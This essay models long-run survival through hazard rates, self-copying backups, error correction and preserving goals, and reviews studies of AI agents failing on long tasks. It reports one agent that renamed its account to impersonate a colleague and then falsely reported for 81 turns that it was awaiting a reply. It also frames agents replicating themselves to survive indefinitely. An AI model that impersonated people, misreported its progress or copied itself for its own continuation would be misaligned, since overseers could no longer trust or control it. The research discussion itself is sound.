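In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues used survival analysis on premodern states and concluded that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed, then levelled off. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), the main database contains 324 states, and a second one, with 291 polities, gives a similar result. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that the causes may include environmental damage, growing complexity,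 inequality, and institutions that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense.

The biggest doubt is what counts as the end of a state. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) explains that the main database uses dates commonly accepted by experts, who seldom define a state's beginning or end explicitly. An ending may be a complete social collapse, a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another, or Rome's change from republic to empire. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge describes a stricter version of the data, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years.

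The choice of cases can also affect the measured trend. Kemp left out 30 polities because their dates were too uncertain or they might not have been states, including Elam and Venice, two of the five longest-lived empires in Ciliberti's sample. Leaving out such survivors makes the hazard at old ages look higher. Very short-lived states may also have left fewer traces for historians to find, which would make the hazard at young ages look too low. Both effects could exaggerate the rise that Scheffer and colleagues report, though neither shows that the rise isn't real.

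Evidence from a single society over time avoids some of these problems, because selection between societies cannot explain a trend within one. *Resilience* describes research on the Pueblo maize farmers of what is now the south-western United States, who went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. Recovery was slower after each crisis than after the one before, as we would expect if the society was losing resilience. Four crises are too few for this to be more than suggestive.

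An institution can also have a constant hazard even though the people in it are ageing. In *Here today, gone tomorrow*, Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg studied Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE and found that their reigns ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years, or about a 6.7% chance of ending each year. Each emperor aged, but how long he had already ruled did not help predict how much longer he would rule.

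### Applying these records to a new kind of agent

These records show that not everything becomes more fragile with age, but none of them shows individual agents whose hazard keeps falling towards zero. For a new kind of agent, such as an AI system, they are more useful as a guide to possible causes than as a source of numbers. Software does not wear out as metal does, but a program can become obsolete as its surroundings change, and repeated modifications can add faults. Which effect is strongest depends on the particular system and cannot be inferred from the lifespans of tortoises or empires.

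A short record of the new agent itself may not show whether its risk rises with age either. Suppose an agent faces a constant 1% annual risk from outside shocks, plus a risk from ageing that starts at 0.001% a year and doubles every seven years. After 30 years its total annual risk has risen only from 1.00% to 1.02%, a change that no realistic amount of data would reveal. The total is about 2% after 70 years and 21% after 100. An observer with 30 years of records could reasonably report a constant risk, and so underestimate the risk at 100 years by a factor of about 20.

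Testing many agents at once would measure the early hazard more precisely, but it would not show what happens at ages none of them has reached. Accelerated testing helps only if it speeds up whatever causes the ageing. For example, running a program through a million inputs in a day may expose its defects, but it cannot reproduce 50 years of changes in the world around it.

Researchers also have to decide when a modified agent is still the same agent. If every major update to an AI system counts as creating a new agent, the system will never appear old, just as a new dynasty resets the age of a Chinese state. If it remains the same agent through every update, its age is a poor guide to the age of its parts. A hazard measured under one definition doesn't automatically apply under the other.

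## Reducing risk with independent copies

A group of copies can have a hazard that keeps falling towards zero even if no copy ever becomes safer, although there is no record of a single agent with such a hazard. An agent with backups fails catastrophically only if it loses every copy before a survivor can replace those already lost.

Suppose an agent keeps N copies of itself in different places. In each period, each copy fails independently with probability m, and the survivors replace the lost copies before the next period begins. Sandberg and Armstrong start from the probability that all N copies fail in the same period, which is mᴺ. If m is 0.1, this probability is 10% for one copy, 1% for two and 0.001% for five.

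One copy has about a 0.003% chance of lasting 100 periods. If survivors replace any losses every period, five copies have a 99.9% chance and a half-life of about 69,000 periods. Most of this gain comes from replacement. Without it, five copies would last about 22 periods on average, compared with 100,000 with it.

Sandberg and Armstrong assume that copying is much faster than destruction. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* considers what happens when recovery is slow. A population still rebuilding after one disaster is vulnerable to smaller ones, and ecologists generally find that long runs of bad conditions increase the risk of extinction because they can outlast the recovery.

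Even with instant replacement, keeping a fixed number of copies only delays the loss of all of them, because the chance that all N fail in the same period stays at mᴺ. Five copies have a 0.005% chance of lasting a million periods.

### How fast the number of copies must grow

Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, showed that adding one copy per period is enough for a positive chance of surviving forever. If each copy has a chance m of failing in a period, the hazards are m, m², m³ and so on, which add up to m/(1 − m). For data stored on hard drives that each have a 50% chance of failing in a year, he calculates a 28.9% chance of surviving forever. With m = 0.1, the chance would be 89%.

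Sandberg and Armstrong prove that much slower growth will do. The number of copies can grow as the logarithm of time, provided that the base of the logarithm, b, is less than 1/m. Using natural logarithms and one starting copy, the number of copies in period t is

N(t) = 1 + ln t / ln b

Raising m to this power gives the hazard in period t:

hₜ = m/tˢ, where s = ln(1/m) / ln b

If b is less than 1/m, then s is greater than 1. Comparing the sum of 1/tˢ with the area under the curve 1/tˢ shows that the hazards add up to at most m(1 + 1/(s − 1)). This bound is finite, so by the finite-sum test the agent has a positive chance of surviving forever. If b is at least 1/m, the hazards add up to infinity and the agent is certain to fail.

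The starting copy is a correction to the published formula, which has only the logarithm. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so an agent following that formula has no copies in the first period and fails immediately. The number of copies, N, must also be a whole number, but rounding changes N by less than one and the hazard by less than a factor of 1/m, which can't make a finite total hazard infinite.

With m = 0.1, keeping N(t) = 1 + 2 log₁₀ t copies gives a hazard of 0.1/t² and an 84% chance of surviving forever. Always rounding the number of copies up raises that chance to 87%, and always rounding down lowers it to 66%. The table uses the unrounded formulas.

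| Number of copies in period t | Survives 100 periods | 10,000 periods | 1 million periods | 1 billion periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 90.5% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 1 + log₁₀ t | 59.0% | 37.3% | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| 1 + 2 log₁₀ t | 84.4% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 84.3% |

The third schedule uses a base of exactly 1/m, and its survival probability slowly falls to zero. The fourth needs only 13 copies after a million periods and 19 after a billion. If each period were a year, an agent as old as the universe would need about 21 copies.

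Nearly all the risk in the fourth schedule comes at the start, when the agent has only one or two copies. If it began with five and added more at the same rate, its chance of surviving forever would be 99.998%. So an agent that starts with a few copies loses very little by adding the rest slowly. There is no slowest schedule that works, because an agent can always delay the next copy by one more period and still have a positive chance of surviving forever.

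Maintaining the copies also requires less copying than the paper suggests. Sandberg and Armstrong calculate how many copies each survivor has to become, on average, to keep the group growing on schedule. Their formula treats m as the fraction of copies that survive, but m is the fraction that fail. The formula therefore gives a long-run figure of 1/m, or ten, instead of the correct 1/(1 − m), or about 1.11. An agent with 21 copies would have to replace about two in a typical period.

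### If each copy also becomes safer

Sandberg and Armstrong extend the theorem to a risk that falls over time as k/tᵅ. They conclude that the number of copies still has to grow logarithmically if α is less than 1. But if survivors replace lost copies in every period, a fixed number is enough. The hazard for N copies is then kᴺ/tᵅᴺ, and its total over all periods is finite whenever N is greater than 1/α.

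For example, suppose each copy's risk is 0.1/√t, so α is one half. Three copies have a total hazard of about 0.0026, which gives them a 99.7% chance of surviving forever. Two copies have a hazard of 0.01/t and are certain to fail eventually, although their survival probability would take about 10³⁰ periods to drop to one half.

The paper requires more copies because it applies the original theorem to its rescaled clock, on which each unit covers more ordinary time as the danger falls. This assumes that survivors replace lost copies only once per unit, so replacement keeps getting slower. An agent has no reason to slow its repairs just because it has become safer. For α = 1, the paper finds that a single backup is enough, which agrees with the calculation for ordinary periods. On the rescaled clock, the number of copies would still have to grow, though extremely slowly.

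### Losses that are not independent

Some correlation between copies does little harm. In one of Sandberg and Armstrong's examples, a fraction of the copies always survive or fail together and the rest are independent. If half of the copies are linked, the agent needs eight to be as safe as it would be with five independent ones. Even if correlation forced the agent to square its number of copies, it would need 169 instead of 13 after a million periods, and the required number would still grow very slowly.

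Common-cause failure, in which one event destroys all the copies together, is much worse. Eubanks points out, as do Sandberg and Armstrong, that a constant risk of this kind makes eternal survival impossible. Extra copies don't reduce this risk, so it sets a floor on the total hazard. With a common-cause hazard of 1 in 10,000 per period and m = 0.1, the half-lives are as follows.

| Copies | Hazard per period | Half-life in periods |
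|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 6.6 |
| 2 | 1.01% | 68 |
| 3 | 0.11% | 630 |
| 4 | 0.020% | 3,466 |
| 5 | 0.011% | 6,301 |
| 6 | 0.0101% | 6,863 |
| Unlimited | 0.0100% | 6,931 |

With four copies, independent losses and the common cause are equally likely to destroy them all. A fifth copy still helps, but any further copies lengthen the half-life by at most 10% in total. Without the common cause, the sixth copy alone would make the half-life ten times as long.

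Engineers often describe this problem with a beta factor, the share of a component's failure rate that comes from events that disable the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) gives a typical range of 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment, and higher values for components that share an environment, a design or maintenance. If each copy has a 10% hazard, a beta factor of 1% implies a common-cause hazard of about 1 in 1,000, which limits the half-life to about 690 periods. The hazard of 1 in 10,000 in the table would require a beta factor of 0.1%, a tenth of the low end of that range.

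Someone who has measured a beta factor only on pairs of components can't tell whether adding copies would make the group much safer. In one model that Lagos and Ávila use, every shock destroys all the components. In another, shocks are more frequent, but each component independently has a 5% chance of failing in each one. Both models can have a beta factor of 5% for a pair, but with five copies, shocks that destroy all of them are 8,000 times as frequent in the first model.

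Estimates can also be too pessimistic. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has reported that uncertainties in its common-cause models could sometimes lead analysts to overestimate the risk. A cautious assumption about one shared failure can affect the result more than everything else in the calculation, so it needs its own evidence.

### Where common causes come from

Keeping copies in separate places removes some shared risks, but not all of them. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, by Baker, Shah and colleagues, describes a New York data centre destroyed in the attacks of 11 September 2001. A second centre across the river took over as planned, but staff could not reach it because of the chaos in the streets, and eventually it could not keep running unattended. The two sites had separate buildings and equipment but depended on the same people being able to travel.

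Copies can also be linked in less obvious ways. An administrator who controls every copy can delete them all by mistake, and if every copy uses the same encryption key, losing the key makes them all useless. Baker and colleagues also calculate how much correlation reduces the value of another copy, using the example of a disk that goes 1.4 million hours between faults on average and takes 20 minutes to repair. If faults are independent, each extra copy multiplies the expected time to data loss by about 4.2 million. If one fault makes others so likely that the next arrives after 200 minutes on average, or ten times the repair time, each extra copy multiplies the expected time to data loss by only ten.

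Copies with the same design can fail together even if nothing connects them physically. Eubanks illustrates this with a game in which acting on an odd-numbered turn is normally safe but is fatal on turn 999. A million identical players who act on every odd turn will all die on turn 999, but a smaller group will survive if some of its members happen to skip that turn. He therefore recommends copies that vary, as living things do, so that an unforeseen danger doesn't affect all of them in the same way.

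Apparently separate AI models can make many of the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If each model had independently gotten half its answers wrong, all 15 would have been wrong on only about 0.003%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was less accurate than the best single model (84.3% against 90.5%).

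These were different models, not copies of one. Using better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. A wrong answer is rarely a catastrophic failure, so these figures can't be used to estimate a common-cause hazard for AI systems. But they are a reason to test whether models fail independently before relying on them as backups for one another.

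The system that manages the copies can also be a common cause of failure, because if it doesn't notice that copies are missing, nobody will replace them. Sandberg and Armstrong propose several independent management systems, with a further system to replace those that fail, forming a slowly growing tree. This addresses faults within the arrangement, but they expect outside dangers that affect every copy to eventually become the main risk.

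### Physical limits

The speed of light and the expansion of the universe limit how many copies an agent can make, but the theorem requires so few that these limits hardly matter. If an agent could never have more than 1,000 copies and m = 0.1, its hazard from independent losses would level off at 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ per period. It would be certain to fail eventually, but almost any other danger would destroy it sooner.

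Energy is a more serious limit, because the agent has to replace about mN copies in every period, forever. Krauss and Starkman argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that, exotic gravitational effects aside, any civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy, whatever the universe's shape or expansion history. If each replacement uses at least some fixed amount of energy, the agent can make only finitely many. It could avoid running out if the expected number of losses were finite, but then the total hazard of a single copy would also be finite, and the agent would have had a chance of surviving forever without backups.

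The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that life could stretch a finite supply of energy by hibernating for longer and longer periods. Krauss and Starkman reply that every alarm clock eventually fails, and that a clock in warm surroundings needs a minimum amount of power. The backup theorem weakens the first objection, because a slowly growing set of independent clocks might never all fail together, but it doesn't help with the second, since every clock needs power. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson's scheme fails if the expansion of the universe continues to accelerate. The book considers reversible computation, which could in principle use almost no energy, more promising, but notes that it can't erase information. Krauss and Starkman argue that this route also fails, because a mind with finite memory must erase some of what it stores.

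The distance that protects copies from a shared disaster can also prevent them from replacing one another. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates that if a civilisation spreads at more than about 26% of the speed of light, most of the volume it eventually occupies will never be able to send a signal to its home galaxy. A disaster at home might leave those regions untouched, but they couldn't send back a replacement. Each region would need its own backups, which would be close enough to share local dangers.

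Finally, all copies are made of matter, which may not last forever. Some physical theories predict that protons decay, but researchers using the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan have looked for this without finding it. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0* (2020) reports that the proton's lifetime must exceed 2.4 × 10³⁴ years for decay into a positron and a neutral pion. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* (2026) gives lower limits of 7.2 × 10³³ and 4.5 × 10³³ years for two other kinds of decay. If protons do decay, a new copy would not help for long, because its atoms would be decaying too.

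### Whether a surviving copy is the same agent

The theorem shows that at least one copy may survive, which matters to the agent only if a copy's survival counts as its own. Eubanks notes that a surviving copy preserves data but not an original oil painting. Backups also don't protect any particular copy. With m = 0.1, each copy lasts ten periods on average, however many others exist.

Whether copies protect a person from death depends on whether a copy would be the same person, which is disputed. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, distinguishes replacing parts of a brain gradually from scanning the brain and loading the result into a computer. Gradual replacement makes it easier to argue that the same person continues, because there is no moment at which one person stops and another starts. But it produces only one copy, so it gives no protection against an accident. Backups require something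 like scanning, which allows the original and the copy to exist at the same time.

Perry argues in *Contrastive Underdetermination Resolution, with Application to Cryonics Revival* that science can't settle whether a person survives in such a copy, but that it is still rational to accept that they do. A copy with all of someone's memories would sincerely remember being the original, whether or not the original had survived. Perry's argument may give people a reason to make backups in case they work, but it doesn't show that the theorem's 84% chance that some copy survives is also an 84% chance that the person does.

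Counting every identical copy as a backup raises a different problem. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, a forum post, discusses the intuition that death matters little if an identical copy lives on. According to the post, such copies may already exist in other quantum branches or other possible worlds. If they count, people already have backups and shouldn't care much about dying. Someone who rejects that conclusion but still wants backups has to explain why a copy in a distant vault counts and one in another branch doesn't, perhaps by requiring that the copy be made from the original.

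The problem is easier if the agent is a group, because a group can recover from losing one member. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* considers software emulations of human brains whose copies diverge but may be willing to sacrifice themselves for the group.

A person who wants to live forever can't just store one perfect copy. Perry (2004) argues that an immortal life has to involve endless personal growth, since repeating a limited set of experiences would not be true immortality. If so, an old backup would become less and less like the person who needs it. Frequent updates would keep the copies alike but expose them to the same errors. Letting the copies develop separately would make them more independent, but it would also make it less clear that they are still the same person.

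## Repairing errors before they become fatal

Repair can lengthen an agent's life by fixing damage before it becomes fatal, even if the agent has no copies to fall back on after a loss. A common argument that catastrophe is inevitable is that small errors accumulate over a long life until they destroy the agent. This argument depends on errors remaining, but repair can remove them.

### A chain of damage and repair

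Suppose an agent is always in one of three states: sound, damaged or failed. In each step, a sound agent becomes damaged with probability q. A damaged agent becomes sound again with probability r, fails for good with probability b, and otherwise stays damaged. A sound agent can't fail without being damaged first.

Every spell of damage ends in either repair or failure, and the chance that it ends in failure is b/(r + b). The agent therefore goes through (r + b)/b spells on average, including the one that kills it. It waits 1/q steps on average for each spell to begin, so it spends (r + b)/(bq) steps sound. While damaged, it has a probability b of failing in every step, so it spends 1/b steps damaged in total, however many spells those steps are spread over. Adding the two gives

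mean time to failure = (r + b)/(bq) + 1/b

Suppose q is 3% and b is 5%. Without repair, the agent lasts about 53 steps on average, 33 of them sound and 20 damaged. If r is 50%, it goes through an average of 11 spells of damage instead of one and lasts about 387 steps, but still spends only 20 steps damaged.

Repair also limits how far the hazard rises with age. Without repair, the hazard is zero in the first step and climbs towards 3% as the share of survivors carrying damage rises towards 60%. With repair, only about 5% of survivors are damaged at any time, and the hazard levels off at 0.26%. The agent's chance of surviving 100 steps is 77% with repair and 11% without it.

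So errors can keep happening without accumulating, though the repaired agent is still certain to fail eventually, like any finite-state system of this kind. Faster repair helps only up to a point, because some damage kills the agent before anyone can repair it. With b at 5%, r can't exceed 95%, and even then the mean life is only 687 steps. With r at 50%, halving b gives a mean life of 740 steps, and halving q instead gives 753.

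The agent has a chance of lasting forever only if the total hazard is finite. If b halved every 100 steps and the other rates stayed the same, damage would keep occurring at the same rate, but the agent would have about a two in three chance of never failing. So even if errors never stop, catastrophe is certain only if the chance that an error becomes fatal stays high enough.

### Voting among unreliable parts

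Repair requires a way to tell damaged parts from sound ones. For stored information, the simplest way is to keep three copies of each bit and reset any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time.

But the device that counts the votes can also make mistakes. The mathematician John von Neumann addressed this problem in his 1956 paper *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. His solution was to carry each bit on a large bundle of wires instead of a single one. At each stage, every new wire takes the majority of three wires from the previous bundle, and the voting device gives the wrong output with probability ε. If a fraction x of the wires in a large bundle are wrong at one stage, the fraction at the next is about

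ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³)

With ε at 1%, the fraction of wrong wires settles at about 1.03% and stays there, however many stages follow. A bit sent along a single wire, with a 1% chance of flipping at each stage, would be wrong 43% of the time after 100 stages. If the voting devices are too unreliable, with ε above one sixth, the fraction of wrong wires drifts to one half and the bundle no longer carries any information.

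A real bundle has a finite number of wires, so there is always some chance that enough voting devices err together to flip the majority. Adding wires makes this exponentially rarer but can't rule it out.

### Memory under constant noise

Von Neumann's design needs wires that run all over the bundle. In *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, Gács studies whether a machine can correct its own errors when each part communicates only with its neighbours. A cellular automaton is an array of identical cells, each of which repeatedly updates its state by a fixed rule that depends on nearby cells. Setting every cell to 0, or every cell to 1, stores one bit. At every update, noise gives each cell some chance of ending up in any state. The automaton remembers the bit if, at every later time, each cell has, say, a better than two in three chance of showing it.

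A finite automaton with this kind of noise always forgets eventually, but an infinite one may remember forever. Whether the infinite version forgets also matters for machines that people could build, because if it does, there is a limit to how long a finite version can remember, however large it is. Otherwise, a larger finite version can remember for longer. In the examples known to Gács, memory time seemed either to be bounded or to grow exponentially with size.

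The mathematician Andrei Toom found rules that let a two-dimensional grid of cells preserve stored information despite noise. In the best-known rule, each cell takes the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. An island of wrong cells then shrinks from its north-east corner, where a wrong cell's northern and eastern neighbours are both correct. The more obvious rule, which takes the majority among a cell and its four nearest neighbours, seems to lose the stored information if noise pushes cells towards one state more than the other.

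The problem is much harder in one dimension. A cell at the edge of a long run of 1s has 1s on one side and 0s on the other, and its neighbours don't show which side is the error. Gács disproved the positive rates conjecture, which many researchers had come to believe and which held that every noisy one-dimensional automaton must eventually lose the information it stores. He organised cells into blocks, so that each block acts as one cell of a more reliable automaton. Those cells form larger blocks, and so on without end. Each level roughly squares the chance of damage, so a chance of one in 1,000 becomes one in a million and then one in a trillion. According to *Strictly local one-dimensional topological quantum error correction with symmetry-constrained cellular automata* (2017), no simpler counterexample was known at the time.

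These results show that constant noise doesn't make forgetting certain in principle, but preventing it requires a system that can grow without limit and keeps checking itself everywhere. Gács points out that running two computers and comparing them now and then doesn't help much, because both will probably develop faults between comparisons, so correction has to be built into every component.

Checking uses energy as well. An automaton is reversible if its present state determines its past, and *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything* (2021) shows that noise quickly erases the information stored in such automata. Correction has to discard information about which error occurred, so it can't be fully reversible, and discarding information produces heat. Toom's rule also gives a simple three-dimensional automaton that computes reliably, but Gács notes that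 nobody could build one of unlimited size, because every cell steadily gives off heat and the cells in the middle would have no way to get rid of it.

### Preserving information

A finite memory can last long enough for practical purposes. Suppose each stored bit has a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of flipping on any given day. A single unprotected bit would have a 0.4% chance of going a billion years without flipping. Now suppose a computer stores several copies of each bit and regularly resets them to the majority value. The expected number of wrong bits in a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) after a billion years is as follows.

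| Copies of each bit | Reset every day | Reset every year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 million | 720 million |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 13 |
| 7 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.00000025 |

With five copies and daily checks, the whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of surviving without an error. On average, the first error would appear after about ten trillion years. Checking once a year instead makes errors about 133,000 times as common, because three copies of the same bit then have a year rather than a day to go wrong between checks.

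Baker and colleagues drew similar lessons from their model of long-term storage. They recommended finding hidden faults quickly, automating repair and making replicas more independent. Hidden faults are a particular problem in archives because a file may go unopened for decades, and by then its backup may have decayed too.

The table assumes that flips are independent and that resetting is harmless, but maintenance can be dangerous. The Long Now Foundation's *Shining a Light on the Digital Dark Age* describes how the social network MySpace permanently lost millions of songs, videos and photos in 2019 while moving its data. In the damage-and-repair chain, if one repair in 50 destroyed the agent, its mean life would drop from 387 steps to 322.

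Keeping the bits intact may not be enough either. *Achieving Digital Permanence* (Blum and Beyer, 2018) distinguishes data integrity, which means that stored values stay accurate and consistent, from digital permanence, which also requires that people can still retrieve and use the data. Andy Warhol's drawings on a 1980s Commodore Amiga, another of the Long Now Foundation's examples, were left in an obsolete format. Majority voting would have preserved those files perfectly but made them no easier to open.

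### Preserving goals

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it possible to store a detailed specification of someone's goals digitally, and that error correction could keep it unchanged for millions or even billions of years. AI-run institutions could pursue those goals for just as long.

The arithmetic supports the claim about storage. An institution could keep all five copies of the petabyte at each of five sites, to guard against fires and accidental deletion as well as flipped bits. If each site has an independent 0.1% chance of losing its data on any day, and the others replace it within the day, the chance of losing all five sites' data at once at some point in a billion years is about 0.04%. This would take 25 times the original storage, which would be expensive for all of the institution's data but cheap for a few crucial files. The calculation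 assumes that someone will supply the electricity and replace worn-out hardware for the whole billion years.

It is much less clear that the goals would remain stable in any useful sense. All 25 copies might depend on the same software, so a single design fault could corrupt every copy or cause it to be misread. Storing a goal's text also doesn't settle what the goal requires in circumstances its authors never imagined. An institution could store the mind of a trusted decision-maker and restart it to ask what the goal meant. But the answer might depend on how people phrased the question, and the mind might not understand the new circumstances well enough to answer.

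Error correction would also preserve any mistake in the original goals. A checker that compares the current goals with the stored original would undo improvements as well as corruption, because it can't distinguish between them. Allowing authorised changes would solve that problem, but then the stability of the goals would depend on whoever authorises the changes.

The checker can also break. Gács assumes that faults change the cells' states but never the rule by which the cells correct each other. If the repair mechanism in the damage-and-repair chain has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking permanently and undetected in each step, the agent's mean life falls from 387 steps to about 294. Even if damage were never fatal while the mechanism worked, the mean life couldn't exceed about 1,053 steps, because the mechanism would last 1,000 steps on average and the agent would survive about 53 more.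 A second checker could monitor the first, but it would also need protection.

### When AI agents make errors on long tasks

Experiments on AI agents give some idea of how errors build up in practice, although an error in these experiments usually ends a task and not the agent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The models had a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each word in a set of common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total.

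All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being error-free by turn 15. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to fall that low. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to a wrong total.

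To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. Even when every earlier answer was correct, most models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the record was part of the problem. Accuracy at turn 100 dropped further when the record contained more errors. They call this effect, in which a model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely, self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct record, but errors in the record still made them worse.

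In the damage-and-repair chain, q doesn't depend on past errors. If each error makes the next one more likely, an effect called self-conditioning, errors can build up much faster than the chain predicts. But self-conditioning doesn't affect all models. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering stayed about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct results, or because the record left out their earlier reasoning. Removing older turns from the record also helped the models that answered directly, but this works only for tasks where the old turns no longer matter.

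Asking Gemma3 models to check their own work improved their accuracy at first, but the checking used up the limited amount of text they could process, and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

The running-total task is artificial, and these models date from 2025. Sinha and colleagues also read records of agents failing on three more realistic benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

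*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses 95 failed runs by six systems in which several AI agents work together, to find where errors enter longer tasks and why they remain uncorrected. The error that led to the failure entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs, evidence against the error was on record before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on.

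An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response removed the error completely. Usually the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it. In one example from earlier research, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for information. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

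Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. The objection about copying the wrong goals faithfully applies here on a small scale, since the agent's memory might be intact and still contain the wrong plan.

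The study can't show how often agents repair their errors, because it includes only runs that failed. If agents fixed 95% of their errors and the rest caused failures, a sample of failures would still consist mostly of unfixed errors. Agents did repair some other errors within these runs. An AI model annotated the runs without a systematic human check, and the judgements about what would have helped are untested. In 26 of 58 runs by one system, a content filter stopped the agent supervising the others, and in 25 of these the surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. This finding doesn't depend on the annotation.

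### A million steps without an error

Voting on each small step can work very well. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move would have counted as failure.

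Their system, MAKER, uses a separate call to a language model for every move. Each call receives the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The system repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is correct with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the correct answer wins is

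1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

To see why, take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead. Reversing every vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times that of the original. The next table gives the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

| Lead required (k) | 1% of votes wrong | 0.1% of votes wrong |
|---|---|---|
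| 1 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | 99.9999% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, with a required lead of three, and it solved the puzzle without an error. A single run is weak evidence about how often the whole system would succeed, but it is stronger evidence about single steps. By the rule of three, the chance of a wrong decision was below about three in a million per step.

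The required lead in votes grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps, much like the number of copies an agent needs to survive. A fixed lead eventually becomes too small as tasks get longer. With 0.1% of votes wrong and a lead of three, a billion-step task would have about a 37% chance of success. The total number of calls grows slightly faster than the number of steps.

Sinha and colleagues also tried majority voting, but it only marginally improved a Gemma3 model's results on the running-total task. Voting may have worked better in MAKER because the errors there were less related. Each call in MAKER starts without any record of earlier mistakes, and when Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on 10,000 random steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. MAKER also discards answers that are very long or badly formatted, because these often come from confused reasoning.

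Some errors were still related. The first two votes were both wrong on more steps than they would have been if errors were independent, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Such steps are dangerous because voting helps only if the correct answer is the most likely one. If the model had a 40% chance of getting a step right and a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes would produce the correct answer only 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten would lower that to 2%. One such step could ruin a task even if voting worked perfectly on the million others.

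The puzzle also suits voting unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan, and all the steps were similar. No move took effect until the vote was over, so in the damage-and-repair chain, voting lowers q, the chance of damage, instead of raising r, the chance of repair. If an action can't be undone, the vote has to come before it. Wang and colleagues cite research in which restored agents repeated actions they had already completed, including payments.

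## Measuring how AI agents fail over long tasks

Tests using running totals and puzzle moves show how errors build up when every step is alike. Most long tasks are more varied, and the main evidence about them comes from METR, the organisation whose tests Ord used for his half-life proposal.

### What a time horizon measures

METR gives AI agents self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. To find out how long a task is, it pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes an average of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs each agent about six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

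S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, S(t) is the agent's chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The curve uses only whether each run succeeded, not when a failed run went wrong.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always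 failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

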